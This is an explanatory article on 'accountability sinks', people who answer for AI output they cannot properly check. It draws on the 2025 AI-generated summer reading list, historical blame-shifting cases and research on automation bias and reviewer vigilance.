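# The accountability sink: employees who take the blame for AI-generated work

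## What is an accountability sink, and when is a person one?

In discussions of AI at work, an accountability sink is an employee or contractor who formally approves or puts their name to an AI system's output, has little power to check or change it, and takes the blame when it is wrong. Often this person is the "human in the loop", who must approve the output before it takes effect. The economist Dan Davies introduced the phrase in 2024 to describe rulebooks and systems that leave nobody answerable. In 2025 the writer Cory Doctorow applied it to a person, a freelance journalist whose summer reading list recommended books that did not exist.

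### The summer reading list

The summer reading list appeared in May 2025 in "Heat Index", a guide to summer that the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed with their print editions. It praised *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir. Both novelists are real, but neither had written the book listed, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, which was the first report on the list. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reported that more than half of the titles were made up. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found that a supposed Cornell food anthropologist quoted in another article did not work at Cornell and did not seem to exist.

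Both newspapers licensed the guide from King Features, a syndication company within the publisher Hearst, and King Features got most of the copy from one freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that Buscaglia acknowledged relying on AI to assemble the 56-page guide. He did his freelance work late at night, after a day job that included editing and proofreading for AT&T. He told Beres and Warzel that he had sometimes seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though they give no figure for the guide. He also told them that people who want so much content "know that I can't write 48 stories".

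Work of this kind once took a small staff. Jason Koebler, a 404 Media journalist who covered the affair, had compiled similar lists as an intern at the Washington Monthly. According to Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Koebler recalled that three interns shared the job, overseen by an experienced journalist and supported by a large fact-checking department. Buscaglia had no such support. He said he sent King Features his first draft, and the company apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, read the section before it was published. Its spokesman Victor Lim told 404 Media, for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that the company had wrongly assumed the syndicator had an editorial process.

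The blame fell on Buscaglia, the freelancer at the bottom of this chain. King Features said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, that he had not disclosed his use of it, and that it would not work with him again. The two newspapers stressed that their newsrooms had played no part, although both had put their logos on the cover. Bauder could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing the copy. Buscaglia agreed with his critics. The list had no byline, but he said it was his and wrote to NPR that "It's on me 100 percent", as The Public's Radio reported in *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*.

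Doctorow thinks this misdescribes the job. In his view, King Features had given one man the work of dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers, which no one could do without AI. Buscaglia's real job, he argues, was to be the human in the loop for a machine that wrote the articles, on a schedule too tight for him to do that well, and he was "being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

Doctorow's account is an interpretation, and part of it rests on an inference from workload. He says that nobody knows whether Buscaglia's boss told him to use AI. The company's written policy forbade it, so any such instruction would have had to be tacit. Buscaglia's own account also suggests he had more choice than Doctorow allows. He told the Washington Post, in an interview that IBJ ran under the title *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, that he began writing in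 February for a March deadline. He had considered looking at Goodreads or ringing local bookshops for the book list before he turned to a chatbot, so he had at least some choice about that one page. The published accounts leave open how many hours the whole guide allowed him, whether he could have asked for more, and whether anyone at King Features wondered how one person was producing so much.

### Davies's accountability sink

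Doctorow credits the phrase to Davies, whose book *The Unaccountability Machine* came out in April 2024. Davies was writing about large organisations in general. His best-known example is an airline gate attendant who tells a passenger that someone with more frequent-flyer points has taken their seat. The passenger complains, but the attendant can only apply rules set higher up, and company policy doesn't allow a conversation with anyone who could change them. The managers who decided to favour frequent flyers never hear the complaint. Davies concludes that the managers have built a sink "to absorb unwanted negative emotion", as quoted in the Portuguese-language blog post *O "accountability sink"* (2024).

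The mechanism has three parts. Someone delegates a decision to a rule or procedure, staff or software apply it case by case, and complaints from the people it harms reach only those who cannot change it. The last part matters most to Davies. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes his condition that a sink has to "break a link", so that feedback from the person affected cannot change how the system operates. The essay *Accountability sinks*, on the blog 250bpm, gives an example. A credit company's cards had space for 24 characters, and the business team chose to reject applicants with longer names instead of redesigning the card, because such names were rare. The applicants never learned why they were rejected and had nobody to complain to.

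Davies concludes from this that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it, and vice versa. He calls this the fundamental law of accountability. It makes more sense as a standard than as a description of how organisations behave, since they plainly do punish people for things those people could not have changed. Organisations can violate it in two ways. The airline's managers have power over the rule but do not answer for it. A reviewer who must sign off the output of a machine they cannot correct is accountable without having that power.

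### How the term turned round

The later usage refers to that reviewer. Davies uses the term for a system that absorbs accountability so that no person bears it, whereas Doctorow uses it for a person who absorbs accountability in place of the organisation. Doctorow does not remark on the change, and others have followed him. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026), a software worker's response to Doctorow, uses the term for the human who is blamed when AI agents' mistakes go uncaught. It quotes Doctorow's example of radiologists who work alongside tumour-detecting software and sign the diagnoses, and so are blamed for tumours the software misses.

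In both uses, the power to make a decision is separated from the duty to answer for it, which is probably why the phrase carried over so easily from one to the other. Davies observes that passengers may want to get angry with the gate attendant but cannot really blame someone who so obviously has no say. The radiologist, by contrast, signs the report, holds a professional licence and, on paper, can overrule the software. This apparent authority makes the radiologist easy to blame, whether or not the working day leaves time to use it.

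Davies's book contains a case that falls between the two. In April 1999 a KLM flight brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport without import papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. KLM later called the order unethical, but said the employees who carried it out had made an "assessment mistake". In the extract that 250bpm reprints, Davies points out that the system's only safeguard was a vague hope that staff would disobey an order if it looked grotesque enough, and that it is unrealistic to expect people to follow instructions ninety-nine times and rebel on the hundredth. Relying on a person who approves AI output all day to catch the rare bad item involves much the same hope.

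Doctorow uses the accountability sink as part of a larger argument about who controls the machine. He borrows the term "centaur" from automation theory for a person whom a machine assists, and contrasts it with the "reverse centaur", a person who assists a machine. He also uses both terms in a May 2025 Pluralistic post about automation and labour. The publisher's description of his 2026 book, which Progressive Geographies reprinted in *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), gives as examples a driver who must deliver without pause, a warehouse worker without toilet breaks and a programmer who reviews impossible amounts of AI-produced code. Only the programmer is likely to be an accountability sink as well. The driver and the warehouse worker suffer from the machine's pace, but nobody asks them to vouch for its decisions.

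In a 2026 essay excerpted by Willison (2026), the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury uses a broader and blunter term, predicting that companies will employ "meat shields", people who are accountable for the machine-learning systems they supervise. His examples include content moderators, data protection officers, lawyers who file a chatbot's fabrications in court, and subcontractors "like Buscaglia". Some of these people have power over the work; a lawyer, for example, can read the cases before citing them. Someone who answers for a machine is an accountability sink only if they also lack the means to control what they answer for.

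### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

Two researchers' terms describe nearly the same position, and each is more exact on one point. The older term, "moral crumple zone", comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of how the press and public assigned fault after accidents with automated systems in nuclear power, aviation and driving. It describes cases where a human is held responsible for what an automated system did, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

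Elish insists that a "moral crumple zone" is more than a scapegoat, because the design of the system largely determines who gets blamed. When the machine has performed to specification, the nearest operator is the only part of the system left to blame. The human may end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. After the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, for example, blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the fault.

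Elish examines public perceptions of blame and sets aside legal theories of liability. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) address legal liability in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, a component that draws unwanted heat out of a device. A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing legal liability for an AI recommendation despite having no part in how the system reached it. In the usual medical arrangement they describe, software uses a patient's electronic records to make a recommendation, such as starting insulin, and the clinician either accepts it or makes a different decision. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make them doubt their own judgement.

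Lawton and colleagues therefore consider whether clinicians understand a decision as well as whether they control it. A doctor may be free to reject a recommendation but have no good way to tell which ones to reject. The researchers argue that clinicians can accept liability much more comfortably for decisions in which they have "genuine understanding and agency", not that clinicians should escape it.

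### Accountability, authority, blame and liability

These arguments easily go wrong if the four terms are confused. Authority is the practical power to change, delay or stop a decision, including the time and information needed to do so. Someone with a formal right to reject an output has little authority if the next one arrives in ten seconds. Being accountable means having to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. A Working Library takes the explanation part of this definition from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who describes an account as a person's story of how something happened and why it seemed reasonable at the time. People who present an AI system's output can bear the consequences, but they often can't explain much because they don't know why the system produced it.

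Blame is a moral judgement that anyone can pass, including on themselves. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty. Strangers blamed Buscaglia, as did the company that had sold his work, and he blamed himself. He was also accountable to King Features, which sanctioned him by ending the relationship, but losing a client is not liability. Blame and liability affect each other. Elish suggests that public perceptions of fault can influence formal proceedings through press coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe themselves at fault may not use their legal rights.

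### Four questions

Whether a particular person is an accountability sink depends on facts about the job, and four questions bring out most of them:

1. Could the person see the relevant facts?
2. Did they have time to check?
3. Could they say no without a penalty?
4. Would they face a sanction for an error?

The first three questions concern authority, and the fourth concerns accountability. Someone who answers yes to all four is a professional with ordinary responsibility for their work. If the answer to the fourth is yes, each no among the first three brings the person closer to being a sink. A human in the loop who answers no to any of the first three is a nominal reviewer. A nominal reviewer who would face no sanction is useless as a check but is not a scapegoat.

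The reading list is a mixed case. Buscaglia could see the relevant facts, since anyone can look up whether a novel exists. He also faced a sanction. King Features dropped him within days, and he doubted that his career would recover. The evidence conflicts on whether he had enough time, because the deadline was weeks away but he was working nights on a 56-page guide. He could have refused to use a chatbot, as the company's policy required. It is unknown whether he could have told King Features that the guide was too much for one person and still kept the work. He deserves blame for failing to look up the titles. It is much harder to blame him for an unchecked guide passing through a syndicator and two newspapers, and Doctorow's label fits that part far better.

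Doctorow contrasts this with an example from his own work. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but could not remember which one. He ran about 30 hours of audio through Whisper, a transcription model from OpenAI, searched the transcripts for the remark, and played the original recording at that point to confirm the wording. He had the source material and the time, and nobody had told him to use the tool. If the quotation had been wrong, the error would still have been his. The fourth answer is therefore the same for both freelancers, and only the other three differ. The comparison favors Doctorow because his task was one sentence and the other freelancer's was a whole supplement, but the size of the task is much of his point.

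None of the four questions is about the employer's intent. Doctorow's phrase "paid to take the blame" suggests a purpose, but the sources on the reading list do not establish one. Using the term in his own sense, Davies writes in a later post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, that managers create some sinks deliberately to protect themselves, while others simply appear once an organisation makes decisions on an industrial scale. People, too, can become sinks with or without anyone intending it. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, another AI output costs very little to produce, but answering for it properly requires someone to attend to the particular case. A manager who increases output without changing the reviewer's hours moves that reviewer closer to being a sink, perhaps without noticing.

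Something similar seems to have happened in Chicago, where the Sun-Times had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout over AI-generated content* (2025). The newspaper's chief executive, Melissa Bell, later explained that soon after she started in September 2024, her staff asked whether to keep running the King Features supplements. She quickly approved them. "I didn't deeply investigate the editions", she wrote, as quoted in Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. Buscaglia began writing the guide months later, and he has said he did not know which newspapers would run it.

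## How does this differ from older ways of shifting blame?

Most of what makes someone an accountability sink is older than AI. German newspapers once employed editors whose main duty was to go to prison for what the paper printed, and American mortgage companies employed people to swear to documents they had not read. Nuclear plant operators and airline pilots have taken the blame for accidents that began with faulty equipment and poor design. But with AI, the signatory often answers for work that no human wrote, and the role has moved into ordinary office jobs.

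### Signing for work one has not read

The closest precedent for the role is the *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", of the German press. The law required newspapers to name a responsible editor, whom the courts could punish for what the paper printed. Some papers gave the title to someone who did little editing and whose real job was to sit out the prison sentences while the actual editors kept working.

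The Imperial Press Law of 1874 abolished censorship but kept this liability. Under the law, as translated in GHDI's *Imperial Press Law*, every issue of a periodical had to carry the responsible editor's name. If the content was criminal, the courts were to punish that editor as the perpetrator unless special circumstances ruled out guilt. Editors often went to prison for insulting the monarch.

Gerland explained in *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs*, an 1889 article on the editor's criminal liability, that the person named by a newspaper was liable simply because it named him, even if he had edited nothing. A publisher who knowingly named the wrong person risked a fine or up to six months in prison, but on Gerland's reading the right person was whoever had really accepted the liability.

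Gerland traced the post to a French law of 1828. The French state could no longer sustain official censorship, so it made each newspaper's designated manager, the *gérant*, a private censor, who had good reason to be strict because the courts would punish him for any lapse. Neither illness nor absence excused him. Even a figurehead who could not recognise the offence was liable, as "a kind of scapegoat". German courts were more lenient. They might excuse an editor who had been gravely ill or whose typesetter had altered the text without his knowledge, but not one who said he could not understand the article or even its language. The supreme court held that the liability existed for exactly such cases.

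The legal scholar Richard Loening thought these rules violated the basic principles of criminal law. Gerland defended them, writing that editors often claimed not to have read an offending article, and that some deliberately left risky ones unread so that the claim would be true. He argued that only a strict penalty would make editors attentive. Critics replied that nobody could read the whole of a large newspaper, and Gerland answered that such a paper should appoint several editors, each responsible for one part.

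Much the same argument supports making a named person answerable for AI output today, because someone who will suffer for an error has a reason to look for it. But the threat of punishment only helps if that person can do the reading, which is why Gerland needed the extra editors. A company that multiplies the output but keeps one reviewer has adopted his penalty without providing enough reviewers to check the work.

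The "robo-signers" of the 2010 US foreclosure scandal show what happens when people sign documents at high volume. In many American states a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it usually supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who says they know the facts of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document-signing team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute in a forty-hour week. He admitted that he did not read the affidavits in full and did not sign them in front of the notary who certified them.

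The signature did not protect GMAC for long. Homeowners' lawyers questioned Stephan under oath about his working routine, and his answers discredited the affidavits. A pace of one signature a minute was also good evidence against whoever set it. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010. In 2012 its parent company and four other large mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Lorraine Brown, the founder of DocX, a document-processing firm where staff signed other people's names, was sentenced to five years in prison. The signers gave the scandal its nickname, but much of the punishment went to the people and companies above them.

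### Operators who take the blame for a machine

Robo-signers had hardly any part in producing the documents they signed. The operators in Elish's studies of the moral crumple zone did act, and some of their actions made matters worse, so it is harder to decide how much they were to blame.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 am on 28 March 1979, when two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. The backup supply was useless because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators, surrounded by alarms, concluded that there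 was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made errors but points out that they had no direct reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves, to save time and money. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control-room design, but still stated that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

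Thirty years later, in 2009, the crash of Air France Flight 447 followed a similar pattern. The Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to France when ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, so control passed to the pilots and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the aircraft. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The stall warning then misled the crew further. It stopped at extreme angles, where the computer rejected its own readings as invalid, and started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

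French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the aircraft gave its crew. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes on this model were prone to icing and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. CNN's report did not mention this until its second half.

The rules for certifying autopilots help explain why the blame fell on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its specification, so only the pilot can have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. An AI supplier that tells customers to check every output divides responsibility in the same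 way. Elish credits automation with making air travel much safer and is not arguing against it.

Investigators can look beyond the nearest operator when they choose to. In February 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, Robin Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told a smaller plane to wait, and 35 people died. According to the 250bpm essay, she told her supervisor what she believed had happened, and nobody punished her. Removing her would not have fixed the conditions she worked in. Her ground radar display was out of service, lights on a new terminal blocked her view, and she had been searching for flight information that a colleague should have passed on.

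### Passing the decision down

Pilots and plant operators are blamed for a machine's failure after it happens, whereas in politics and administration a superior often hands a difficult decision to a subordinate before anything has gone wrong. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three ways officials avoid blame. They can manage how events appear to the public, arrange who holds which responsibility, or choose policies that leave them little to answer for, such as following fixed procedures instead of using their own judgement. Delegation is an example of the second and leaves a subordinate to blame, while fixed procedures come close to Davies's accountability sink, where there is nobody to blame.

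The British government's handling of a prison escape in 1995 shows how delegation can shift blame. Three prisoners broke out of Parkhurst, a high-security prison on the Isle of Wight. Two years earlier, ministers had turned the Prison Service into an agency with its own director general, Derek Lewis. When an inquiry criticised the service, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, argued that he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations, and dismissed Lewis. Lewis complained that Howard had constantly interfered in operations, which suggests that Howard had not kept to this division of duties before the escape.

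In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still argued for holding individuals responsible for their own contributions. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who applied the problem to computing and used the Therac-25 radiation machine as an example because so many programmers and executives were involved. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the responsibility that this leaves unassigned. An organisation can easily avoid the problem of many hands by blaming a named signatory, since everyone can see whose name is on the page.

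*Shifting the Blame* (2012), a paper by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, suggests that delegating a decision shifts punishment to the person who makes it. Participants played in groups of four. The first player could choose a fair split, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave nine points each to the first two players and one point each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. Afterwards, one of the last two players could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. When the first player chose the unfair split, that player received most of the punishment. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, most of the punishment went to the second. First players also delegated more often when they could be punished, so at least some of them seem to have expected this.

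The second player in that experiment deserved some blame, however, because they could have chosen the fair split but earned nine points by choosing the unfair one. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman studied an intermediary closer to a nominal reviewer, who could choose only between two unfair splits. Participants still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player had chosen an unfair split directly. The effect disappeared when the intermediary only set off a random draw. People seem to need to see someone make a choice before they blame them, even if the choice couldn't have helped. An "approve" button gives that kind of choice to a reviewer who has no time to read. However, these were laboratory games with small stakes, and no participant's job was at risk.

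### What AI changes

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, rejects the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. It recalls that the car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) presented car safety as a responsibility that makers shared. The paper argues that many current approaches to AI safety repeat the industry's mistake by "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and users. Comparing the roles feature by feature largely supports the paper's argument, but not completely.

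| | Titular editor | Robo-signer | Operator or pilot | Reviewer of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author to share the blame | The journalist | Staff and lawyers who prepared the affidavit | Designers and managers, at a distance | Often nobody, for the particular output |
| Volume | One issue at a time | About 10,000 documents a month | Rare emergencies | From a few items to thousands |
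| Chance to question the maker | Good | Possible, but not at that pace | None in an emergency | Can ask the system, but cannot rely on its explanation |
| Errors look like errors | Usually, to a careful reader | Often not, without the loan file | Alarms sound, but can mislead | Often not |
| Where the role exists | Newspapers | Mortgage servicing | Control rooms and cockpits | Most work with text, code or case decisions |

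High-volume signing and signing documents without checking them both predate AI. Stephan was already signing a document a minute without it, and unchecked signatures go back even earlier.

Unlike older publications, AI-generated work has no human author to take or share the blame. Under the press law of 1874, an editor charged with negligence could escape punishment by naming the author, if a German court could reach that person. Even an editor who ran his own paper might share the blame with the author. In 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, and the writer Walter Kreiser to eighteen months in prison each for Kreiser's article on secret rearmament. Buscaglia, the freelancer behind the summer reading list, had no author to name. Engineers built the chatbot and a company sold it, but none of them decided to credit Isabel Allende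 with a novel she had not written. The difference is smaller when a colleague wrote the prompt and passed the result on, because that colleague can answer for part of it.

When AI generates the work, the signatory also has no author to question. A titular editor could ask the journalist where a claim came from, and Stephan could in principle have asked for the loan file. A reviewer can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reply is newly generated text and may not describe how the system produced the original answer. Source documents can give the reviewer another way to check the work, as Doctorow's podcast recording did. Without a source or an author to consult, the reviewer may have to redo the work to check it properly.

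AI is less clearly new in how its errors look. False affidavits looked enough like true ones to satisfy courts for years. AI systems bring that problem to work where reviewers could once expect a careless writer to leave gaps or clumsy phrasing. The invented novels, for example, were credited to real authors and had tidy descriptions.

The most important difference is probably that the role now reaches more people, although this is a change of degree. Few people ever worked in a reactor control room or signed foreclosure papers for a living. The lawyers, programmers and radiologists in Kingsbury's and Doctorow's examples were already in their jobs when the software arrived. Unlike a *Sitzredakteur*, who knew he was being paid to take the blame, a programmer whose job has slowly changed from writing code to approving it may never have agreed to take it.

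### Blaming the computer instead

Organisations can also shift blame onto the machine. Killoran and Park (2026) write in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that a hospital whose software has given harmful advice may suggest that "the algorithm made the decision". This creates an accountability sink in Davies's sense, because it hides the people who chose the data, designed the system and decided to use it.

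Both accounts can appear in one dispute. In 2023 the families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. They alleged that it denied post-hospital care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew it had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still going on when Killoran and Park published their article in April 2026.

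Here the families blame the algorithm, while the company says people made the decisions. UnitedHealth's defence does not accuse any individual reviewer, but if reviewers made every decision, they also made any wrongful denials. Killoran and Park also cite a 2026 news report that an AI coding tool had caused outages at Amazon's cloud business. Amazon attributed both incidents to user error.

An organisation that uses both a program and a human reviewer can attribute a decision to either one, depending on who is asking. A customer who wants a decision reversed may give up when told that the system made it, because nobody can argue with a system. A court or regulator may want to know that someone exercised judgement, and the organisation can then point to the reviewer's approval. The organisation does not have to plan this, because its customer service staff and its lawyers may each give the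 answer that works for them without comparing the two.

Killoran and Park think investigators should treat complaints about the computer as clues instead of dismissing them as scapegoating. When people say they could not change the system's decision, this suggests that the system has taken over authority that belonged to them. A reviewer who says this contradicts an employer who insists that humans made every decision. Working records can help settle who is right, and in Stephan's case it was enough to ask how many documents he signed in a month.

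## Why do reviewers of AI output miss errors?

Reviewers of AI output often have too little time to check it. Even those with enough time miss many errors, because people are bad at watching for the occasional mistake of a machine that is usually right. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), Fan and Chang gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words and asked them to mark its problems. The students caught 54% of the twelve planted errors, which included fabricated citations and conclusions that contradicted the data. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

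The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator spends most of the day watching a system that works, and has to step in when it fails in some unfamiliar way. Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to both tasks and would get worse at stepping in because they no longer practised the job.

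### Too little time per item

Jeffrey Stephan signed about one foreclosure affidavit a minute. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna worked far faster, according to an investigation that the news organisation ProPublica published in March 2023. A Cigna system called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that the company would pay for, and sent mismatched claims to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

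Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, and was used for common, low-cost procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had used an algorithm in place of the individual review by a doctor that it owed them. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Whether or not PXDX counts as AI, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval added nothing to the software's decision.

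Milder time pressure also makes review worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on how institutions can keep up with AI-generated submissions, cites a 2017 study of American patent examiners by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. People wrote those applications, so the effect does not depend on AI.

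Time pressure may make people rely more on automated advice without clearly making them accept more of its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs, shown for two, five or ten seconds, were of the same person. Participants first answered alone, then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. It improved their accuracy most at two seconds, which suggests that they relied on it more when they had less time to look. They did not accept significantly more of its wrong answers at that speed, but each person saw only two wrong answers per time limit, too few to rule out a modest effect.

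Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

Time pressure can also change how much AI output people agree to review at once. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in hackathons (short programming contests) said they preferred to take AI-written code in small pieces they could check. When time ran short, they accepted larger pieces and looked at them less closely. An experiment that shows everyone the same items at different speeds would miss the shift to larger pieces.

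### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It can affect people who have time to check and know the system makes mistakes. In 2025 a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

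Doctors offered flawed ChatGPT advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those offered good advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

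Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, more cleanly isolated the effect of attributing work to AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The exercise had five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the right ones. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient.

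When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave a mark on average 1.4 points from the fair one. The researchers estimated with a regression that labeling the suggestion as AI-generated increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the suggestion was too lenient. Most of the error therefore occurred even without the AI label, and teachers stayed close to whatever mark they saw first.

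The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many office systems also make rejecting an item more work than approving it, because approval takes one click and rejection requires filling in a form.

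Of the experiments that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. Experts can also trust algorithms too little. Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the subject found people overriding algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. A reviewer who knows the field and has time to think is therefore better placed to catch errors than most of these experiments suggest, but a nominal reviewer usually lacks the expertise, the time or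 both.

### Rare errors

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for hours tends to stop looking properly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15% within the first half hour, according to Voss's blog post on the history of monitoring. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated operator could not keep watching a screen on which little happens.

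Rarity also causes misses that do not depend on fatigue. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, also described by Voss, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and at least 30% when they were rare. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where people missed more of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rare.

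A more accurate AI system gives its reviewer fewer errors to find but makes each one harder to catch. It also gives the reviewer less reason to be suspicious. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment with 577 people and AI error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. Participants relied less on the AI after seeing more errors. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as errors get rarer.

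Checking less as a system improves can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which finding an error takes κ minutes on average. An error caught in time takes R minutes to repair, and one that slips through takes c minutes to deal with later. Checking is worth the time only if the share of faulty drafts is above κ / (c − R). If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, reading every draft takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty.

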